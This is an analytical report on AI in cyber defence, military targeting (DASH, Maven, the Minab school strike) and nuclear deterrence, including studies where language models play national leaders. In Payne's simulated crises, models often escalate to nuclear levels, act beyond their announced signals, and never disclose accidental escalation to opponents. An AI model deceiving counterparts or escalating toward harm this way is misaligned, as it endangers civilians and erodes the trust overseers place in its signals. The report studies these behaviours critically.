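Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by giving defenders the stronger model first. It offered Mythos 5 only by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains. Unlike Mythos 5, the generally available Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that the earlier Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. When a software maker fixes one of these before attackers learn of it, the fix removes a step from attack graphs around the world. OpenAI similarly reserves a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users.

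Restricting a model's release delays wider access to its capabilities for a limited time. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers cannot withdraw open-weight models after release, and users can often remove the safeguards. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security, although neither model completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November, so Mythos 5's lead on this measure was about five months. If the gap stays between four and seven months, open models will reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

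Defenders have advantages during that time. They can give a model full knowledge of the network, which an intruder has to gather step by step, and they can test for weaknesses without worrying about setting off alarms. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. The British government has begun to use such models to defend its departments, though *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a model with a high benchmark score may not perform as well on real systems.

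A defender who finds a weakness must still repair it without interrupting the organisation's work. The defender also has to close or watch every open route, because an attacker needs only one. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The evidence from 2026 supports that view for organisations that are slow to install updates. The evidence is much weaker for well-run networks with staff who respond to alarms, since the published range results do not cover such networks and the attacks seen so far were mostly preventable.

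Cheap planning also changes which repairs are worth making. In the small graph, closing the link from R to T lengthens the attack from 8 hours to 11. Three extra hours might discourage a skilled person who has other targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, so those hours would cost an attacker using such a model about $33. Repairs that only slow an intruder down therefore lose most of their value, unless the delay gives someone time to notice and respond.

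## Planning tools in military staffs

Military staffs have to check their plans before anyone carries them out, because a failed strike can kill the wrong people. A failed attack on a computer network, by comparison, may cost the attacker a few dollars. Software can now produce parts of military plans in seconds. How much this helps depends on how good the plans are and whether people can still check them properly.

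### How a staff works out its options

A commander tells the staff what an operation should achieve, and the staff works out several *courses of action*, or ways to achieve it. Each one sets out which units take part, what they do and when, and what support they need. The staff considers how the enemy might respond, compares the options and recommends one. The commander chooses, and the staff writes the detailed orders.

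Software can help military staffs with much of their planning. It can put reports from many sources on one map, match weapons or aircraft to targets, calculate routes and fuel, check an option against limits such as time, and rank the results. Testing options in simulated battles would also require an accurate simulator.

Matching aircraft to targets is easy to show with two of each. The numbers are flight times in minutes.

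| | Target X, under cloud | Target Y, clear sky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft 1, infrared-guided weapon | 20 | 40 |
| Aircraft 2, satellite-guided weapon | 40 | 30 |

Sending aircraft 1 to X and aircraft 2 to Y takes 50 minutes of flying in total, and swapping the destinations takes 80. A program that minimises flying time picks the first option. If cloud blocks an infrared sensor needed for that option, only the second will work, but the program will pick it only if the task description includes the weather.

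People still set the aim and approve the result. US procedure requires people to vet and approve every target, whether or not software suggested it, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Legal advisers review each target, and a three-star commander usually approves it.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software in Las Vegas in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built tools for one part of a battle manager's job, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working without the tools.

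| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | match weapons to targets | work out whole courses of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| People alone | baseline for comparison | 3 options in about 16 minutes | about 19 minutes, 48% of options viable |
| With software | decisions 7 times faster, 3 times as many valid solutions | 10 options in about 8 seconds | under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

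In the Air Force's DASH-1 sprint, battle managers worked through a combat scenario unaided, then a similar one with new software tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software made about as many errors as people did. Because everyone worked unaided first, some of the improvement with the tools may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half the participants start with the tools.

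DASH-2 produced the most striking difference in speed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software generated options about 400 times as fast as the staff. But a Space Force general involved in the project said some options would not have worked. The errors were subtle and therefore harder for a reviewer to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general's example was an infrared weapon chosen for a target in cloudy weather.

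The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more positive and reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that one adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, although this is a projection and not a test result. The general's remarks are consistent with this account if the staff's own options also contained errors, and DASH-3 suggests that human options often do.

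### What 97 per cent means

DASH-3 used harder problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options humans produced.

The human score of 48 per cent reflects deliberately difficult conditions, which the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The participants had an hour, under pressure, to solve problems outside their normal training. They had read about 20 pages of briefing documents and often forgot or misremembered the details. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified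 substitutes for the networks and data they knew. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably score higher.

The software's score also depended on human work. The company behind the best tool had tidied the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing documents so that its program could read them. The time of under a minute does not include this preparation, which somebody would have to repeat in a real operation as the information changed.

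Reporting only the best of seven tools also makes the score look better. Suppose that 85 per cent of each tool's options are viable, and that the Air Force scores 20 options from each. Any given tool then has about an 18 per cent chance of scoring 95 per cent or more, but there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one of the seven will. A fair estimate would require testing the winning tool again on new problems.

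Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of options scored or the results of the other six tools. The Air Force ran the experiment, judged the options and announced the outcome, and "viable" is partly a matter of opinion. Independent judges who did not know which options came from software would make the comparison more convincing. The gap of 49 percentage points is probably too large to be luck, so DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that good software can beat stressed people on unfamiliar problems. It provides little evidence about how well the plans would work in practice, because no aircraft flew and the simulation could not fully include the effects of weather, which organisers added by hand.

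A "viable" output could still need work, and one participant described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in developing a plan that a force can execute. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent.

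That arithmetic is a reason to look at whole planning processes. The vendor of Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI agents into planning at major commands, claims that its software makes planning 36 per cent faster. If that means 36 per cent more plans in the same time, each plan takes only about 26 per cent less time. The figure comes from a company selling the product, and it measures speed, not the quality of the plans.

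### Maven in the war on Iran

The US military was already using another planning system at scale. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to search drone footage for possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the project's successor, the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The system combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can rank possible targets, identify the unit best placed to strike each one, and propose a course of action, including the direction of attack and the weapon. After a strike, it can review damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes.

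More than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A year earlier, a senior Pentagon official had said that fewer than 50,000 of three million personnel used any form of AI in their jobs, The War Zone reported.

Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude, though accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a limited role, in which such models quickly scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The government has since barred Anthropic from this work because the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

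The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

That pace did not end the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that by July the US commander had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Maximising the number of targets hit is a different goal from ending a war on acceptable terms. Targets hit are easy to count, but nobody knows how to write an acceptable end to a war as a condition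 that software could test. The failure to achieve that end therefore reflects the choice of strategy more than the quality of the software.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so accounts of the strike rest mainly on unnamed officials.

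Most accounts of the strike on the school in Iran agree that the US military was using old information. The Washington Post found that the school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, and satellite images showed a play area by 2017. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, worked out the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. One of the Post's sources said officials had listed the building as a factory.

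The military had earlier chances to correct the record. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years before, but that others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. The same danger would arise in the PDDL manual's shelling example if the planner's list left out a friendly unit.

Accounts differ more on AI's role. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile and review target lists. The base would have been a *deliberate target*, chosen in advance, and people would normally have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet, since even Iranian business listings showed a school there. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of whether the system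 then in use would have caught the error.

Other accounts are more open to the possibility that AI contributed to the error. The Post reported that Maven had suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance during the planning. Klare writes that a preliminary military assessment found that the school had got onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. O'Connor mentions media reports of too much reliance on AI. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably on a target list already, because the United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades.

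The most damaging claim, reported by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were built into the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this account is right, the software had identified the problem and commanders chose to go ahead anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

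The public evidence therefore points to an old record and a human decision to skip a check. It does not establish that AI chose the school, though AI may have contributed indirectly. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets might not have received an updated review because of the campaign's speed and scale, which Maven helped make possible.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

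If software generates options almost instantly, the time people need to check them limits how fast a staff can work. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking all of one tool's solutions at a minute each would take more than 100 hours. A staff could check only the few options the software ranks highest, but it would then depend on that ranking.

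A target list is different because reviewers must check every target that a force strikes. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, or 4,800 minutes in total, and 2 per cent of proposed targets are wrong. The table assumes reviewers catch nine in ten errors when they have plenty of time and half when they are rushed.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Wrong targets | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
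| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 48 | 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

With these invented catch rates, ten times as many targets lead to 50 times as many mistaken approvals. Mistaken approvals grow faster than the number of targets whenever reviewers miss a larger share of errors as they hurry. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators in the Iran war had very little time to review each target. Klare describes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, which could make review a formality even when there is enough time. Better software could make this bias worse. If 97 per cent of options are sound, a reviewer sees about 32 good ones for every bad one and may stop looking closely.

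The strike rate exaggerates the time pressure, however, because a staff can review deliberate targets long before a war begins. The United States and Israel spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists. But a record that was accurate when someone approved it may be wrong by the day of the strike. The United States also added hundreds of locations to its list in the last weeks before the war, when there was less time to review them, although the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

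Defenders of planning software reply that people's plans also contain many errors. More than half the human options in DASH-3 were not viable, and Albergotti's sources attribute the Minab strike to human analysts. Software should therefore be compared with an ordinary staff, whose work also needs checking. This is a good argument for using software to plan the same number of strikes, but a weaker one when software increases the number. If the share of wrong targets in the example fell from 2 to 1 per cent, the rushed reviewers would still approve five wrong targets a day, 25 times as many as before.

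Software can also take over some of the checking. It might clear 900 of the 1,000 targets and send the 100 most doubtful to people, who would again have 48 minutes for each. Safety would then depend on whether the software was right about the 900 that nobody examined. Software is good at finding old records, conflicting entries and changes between satellite images, but less good at judging whether a strike is worth the risk to civilians.

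More checks help only if they use different information. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same outdated record, they may both miss the same error every time. Albergotti writes that reviewers at Minab who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target. A few minutes with a recent image or a business directory might have saved the school, even if another hour with the same file would not have.

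Central Command's changes after the strike partly address this. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven that help it reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the review of planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. A person has to act on each flag and update the record, and ignored warnings were already part of the problem at Minab.

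Careful reviews after strikes are needed to judge whether these changes work. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that without them nobody can tell whether AI tools are making things better or worse. Cohen reports that the military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, but by early July it had not ordered the third and most thorough stage for Minab. One official said that the separate investigation had replaced it. Central Command had restricted access to information from that investigation, including some that could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they had reduced harm to civilians.

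## Nuclear deterrence and simulated crises

A military staff can change its procedures after a mistaken strike, but it may not have that chance after a nuclear war. Nuclear-armed governments therefore try to prevent such a war by threatening to retaliate. Better planning could weaken that threat if it helped one side destroy the other's weapons before anyone could use them. It could also change how leaders behave in a crisis. Researchers have begun to study this by having language models play the leaders.

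### Surviving a first strike

*Nuclear deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. Country B does not attack country A because it expects A to destroy B's cities in response. The threat works only if some of A's weapons, and the means of ordering their use, would survive B's attack. This ability to retaliate after a first strike is called *second-strike capability*. Countries protect it by moving launchers, hiding submarines at sea and burying missiles in hardened silos.

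Suppose A has 100 mobile launchers and no other nuclear weapons. B attacks them all at once and destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher may not persuade B to attack. Let P be the chance that no launcher survives, G the value to B of a fully successful attack, and L the loss from any retaliation. Attacking is better than doing nothing only if P × G is greater than (1 − P) × L. At 90 per cent, B is deterred if losing a city would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. At 37 per cent, a loss about 0.6 times the size of the gain is enough to deter B. But if B believes that A is about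 to attack, doing nothing also looks disastrous, and B may strike at odds it would otherwise reject.

### Detection, weapons and planning

To destroy a mobile launcher, B has to know where it is when the weapon arrives, and the weapon has to work. If B locates each launcher 95 per cent of the time, firing more weapons at known positions cannot raise p above 0.95. Even the best plan therefore has at most a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100.

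Planning matters more once B has found the launchers. Suppose B knows the positions of all 100 and has 200 weapons, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. With two weapons per launcher, p is 0.99 and B has a 37 per cent chance of destroying every launcher. If B instead aims three weapons at each of 50 launchers and one at each of the other 50, its chance falls to 0.5 per cent. A bad plan can therefore waste a strong force, but B can find the even split with a calculator, and no other plan for a single wave does better. To raise its chance of destroying every launcher to 90 per cent, B needs another 100 weapons.

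B could improve its odds by attacking in two waves. The first 100 weapons would leave about ten launchers, and B could aim ten of its remaining weapons at each. But B would need fast, accurate damage reports, and the surviving crews could launch while B was collecting them.

AI could also help B find launchers, for example by searching satellite images or deciding where to point the satellites. The same tools could help A choose less predictable routes and place decoys. Which side gains more depends on sensors, terrain and the number of launchers, so better planning tools do not necessarily favor either side.

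The calculation also changes if the launchers share a weakness. Suppose they all depend on one communications network, and B has a 10 per cent chance of disabling it. With p at 0.95, B's chance of preventing retaliation rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10.5 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.006). In the extreme case, B's tracking system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails completely. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but B now destroys all of them 95 per cent of the time. Finding a route into a command network is a planning task, so better planners may threaten second-strike forces most by helping attackers do this.

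An attacker's weapons can share a weakness too. If there is a 20 per cent chance that all of B's weapons contain the same undiscovered fault, its 90 per cent chance of success falls to 72 per cent. A can also add forces that fail for different reasons. Suppose A has four submarines at sea, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being found and destroyed. Even if B could destroy every launcher on land, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying all four submarines.

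### Beliefs about a rival's AI

Neither side knows these probabilities. If B's true success rate were 99 per cent per launcher, it would have a 37 per cent chance of succeeding 100 times in a row, so such a run could not establish a rate of 99.9 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in that rate would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, and no country can rehearse a surprise attack on another's launchers even once. If a planning program estimated the rate at 99.9 per cent when it was really 99, it would put the chance of succeeding against all 100 launchers at 90 per cent instead of 37.

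This uncertainty discourages attack as long as leaders recognise it. But they may trust the program's estimate too much, or overestimate what a rival's program can do. If A wrongly believes that B can track all of A's launchers, A may put its forces on higher alert, let local commanders launch without further orders, or strike first. A false belief about AI could therefore start a war even though AI could not enable either side to win it.

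Faster planning can likewise lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Suppose a warning leaves 25 minutes, and the staff needs 15 of them to prepare options. Software that prepared them in one minute would give the leader 24 minutes to decide instead of ten. But if the rival used its own software to organise an attack with less warning, the leader could lose that extra time. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's 2023 book *AI and the Bomb* for the more pessimistic view that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals on which deterrence depends.

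### Threats that carry themselves out

Retaliation does little for a country that has already been destroyed, so an attacker may doubt that its surviving leaders would order it. A government could remove that doubt by building a system that launches automatically after an attack. In planning terms, the system follows a fixed policy. It launches if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the capital.

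*Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments on nuclear threats backed by automated systems. According to Payne's summary, the experiments found that such threats may be more credible because the systems reduce human control. The surveys measured how people judged hypothetical threats, and a government might respond differently to a real one.

Removing the person who decides whether to launch makes an automatic system more credible, but that person might also have noticed a false alarm. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance over 50 years is about 5 per cent. If two rivals each have such a system, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over that period is nearly 10 per cent. The system deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes that nobody can switch it off. A government unsure whether it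 could retaliate after a nuclear attack has the most reason to build one, but its sensors may also be the least reliable.

### Language models as national leaders

Better predictions of an opponent's moves could help leaders avoid a war that neither side wants. However, the game-playing programs that reached superhuman level practised under known rules, and there are no records of nuclear wars between great powers for a program to learn from. Researchers have therefore used simulated crises to study how language models behave.

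*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

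Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer and more interactive game in early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more warheads and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

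On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then announced an intended action, called its *signal*, and chose its actual one. The two did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, so neither could see the other's current signal or action, but each could later check whether the other's action had matched its signal.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne assigned each action a number that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A return to pre-crisis positions counted as 0. The side whose action had the higher number generally gained territory, in proportion to the difference between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the game.

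### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point would win. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Actions that matched the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% |
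| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% |

When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced. When they were higher, most of its actions went further than it had signaled. Gemini was unpredictable throughout. GPT-5.2 changed the most, depending on whether there was a deadline. Without one, it stayed restrained while opponents gained ground, and its highest action in a typical game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median of its highest actions rose from 175 to 900.

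In one deadline game, Claude was about one point from victory on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to attack major cities and won outright. Claude's predictions were the most accurate in the tournament, with an average error of 85 points on the scale, but it still made a rare and decisive mistake. An adviser that predicts a rival well in ordinary weeks could similarly fail during a crisis.

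All six of GPT-5.2's wins in its 12 games against other models came in games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, this would happen only about 3 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably more than luck. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios themselves. One deadline scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and another of the government's overthrow. To isolate the deadline's effect, a researcher would need to run the same scenario with and without it.

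No model chose any of the eight actions below 0, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The models did sometimes de-escalate by reducing the level of violence, and they chose to return to pre-crisis positions 45 times, in about 7 per cent of all choices.

Threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes announcements and deployments. For actions numbered 450 or higher, the paper gives a rate of 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in another. Payne's own essay on the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25 per cent figure to the use of tactical weapons, but in the paper it covers all 268 nuclear-level actions.

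### What the 95 per cent counted

Press coverage focused on a figure of 95 per cent, which has referred to different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) first applies it to threats of nuclear strikes, then to games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, and then, in a quotation from Payne, to games with tactical nuclear use.

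The paper's definitions explain some of the confusion. *Nuclear signalling* starts at level 125, where a government announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At least one side reached that level in all 21 games, and both did in 20 (95 per cent). Payne also reports that 20 games, coincidentally the same percentage, reached level 450, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target.

The paper gives results for each model as percentages of 14, because a game against itself counts twice. The table converts them into numbers.

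| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 or higher: nuclear signalling | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| 450 or higher: labelled "tactical use" | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 850 or higher: labelled "strategic threat" | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000: strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The "tactical use" row overstates how often a model decided to use a weapon, because it includes every action numbered 450 or higher, including two threats. At 850, a government targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. A model that jumped from conventional fighting to 850 would count as a user of tactical weapons without having fired one. Three times in the tournament, a government made such a threat before anyone had reached the tactical level. Tactical weapons were therefore used in at most twenty games, and the published totals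 do not give the exact number.

These actions were also rarer than the share of games suggests. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had made another such choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, or about 11 per cent. Games averaged 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 8 per cent chance of being at this level, about 92 per cent of games would include at least one.

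Strategic nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about an expected first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725 (a series of tactical strikes), and the game's accident rule raised both to 1,000, the value for strategic nuclear war. According to some footnotes in the paper, GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

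### Rules that favoured escalation

The accident rule applied to actions at 125 or above. The simulation had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, of replacing the chosen action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Payne intended the rule to represent failures such as miscommunication or unauthorised action.

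Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and could only escalate the conflict, whereas real failures can also delay an attack or stop an order from arriving. The accident rule could turn a nuclear threat (350) into tactical nuclear use (450), the next step up. In two games, it raised GPT-5.2's choice to strategic war, which ended the game before the model could respond. The results would be easier to interpret if the tables separated chosen actions from accidental ones.

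Worryingly, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts suggested considering this. Opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate aggression. Human governments have made the same mistake, and direct communication between them is meant to prevent it.

The scoring favoured escalation even without accidents. A side that chose a higher action gained territory, and in the game that Claude nearly won, one threat against cities reversed almost the whole contest. Nuclear attacks destroyed forces, but winning depended on territory, not on how many people or cities survived. A government that cared about its population would often prefer a small territorial loss to a nuclear exchange, but the scoring did not count that preference.

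In one scenario, the models were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction. In the first-strike scenario, they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, while hesitation meant "total annihilation". This leaves out second-strike capability, the main reason not to strike first, so Gemini's choice of strategic war in that game is weak evidence that it would recommend attacking a country that could retaliate.

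Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting had steered the models. He replied that the setting did not dictate their choices, because each model played both countries and they behaved very differently under identical instructions. This is a good reply to the claim that the models were only repeating Cold War history. But the rules may still have affected the overall level of escalation, because a rule can make every model escalate more and still leave large differences between them.

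*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces part of the behaviour to training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the threats without the doubts. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training models on different collections of text and comparing their choices.

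Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this without access to the training. He also says that the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with statistical confidence. He expects newer models to behave differently.

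### Nuclear choices without a game to win

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in a test without turns, territory or victory. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. Half of these were crises, in which the model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

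Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. These percentages count answers, whereas Payne's headline figures count games, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in all eight of its deadline games but almost never recommended nuclear use when it faced a single question, so its behaviour evidently depends heavily on the task.

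Adding to the prompt that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 8.3 points, but the change was not statistically significant for five of the eight models. The country being advised made a larger difference, with the rate averaging 31 per cent across models for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine, and some responses about China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

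The models' answers were often inconsistent. All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who consulted such a model once could not know whether it would give the same advice again. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

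The test's multiple-choice format left out options that real advisers have, such as suggesting private talks, consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models were more or less willing than officials to make nuclear threats.

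### What a game score cannot measure

A win in Payne's tournament is a poor measure of planning skill. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline and lost most of its games with one, so a ranking based on either set alone would mislead. The scoring also rewarded actions high on the escalation ladder so strongly that a simple program following a fixed rule, such as always choosing one step above the opponent's last action, might have done well without planning. Playing the models against such programs would show how much their reasoning contributed. A player could also lose because it valued avoiding nuclear war more than territory, which would reflect its goals rather than its ability.

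The models' choices are also weak evidence of how deployed systems would behave. Payne's prompts told the models to act as leaders with particular personalities, including one described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. A real planning tool would more likely summarise intelligence or compare options for officials who could question it. Jensen and colleagues point out that a deployed model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic model and needs separate testing. As in other tests, a model may also act differently if it recognises that nothing is at stake.

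Panda and Reddie object to treating such games as a substitute for human wargames, because games between models provide data about models, not about how people make decisions under pressure, which is what human wargames are meant to study. They see more value in using AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an opponent's responses and analyse the transcripts afterwards.

The games can still reveal problems that officials should look for. Payne's results show that a model can appear restrained in one setting and escalate sharply in another, so a few reassuring tests are not enough. The results from Jensen's group show that testers also need to ask the same question more than once. A tool that frequently lists a nuclear threat among its options could also make such threats seem normal, even if a person always makes the final choice.

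### Promises to keep humans in control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the pledges vary in form and strength. North Korea and Israel are not on their list. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries adopted a non-binding document that promised human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that China did not sign.

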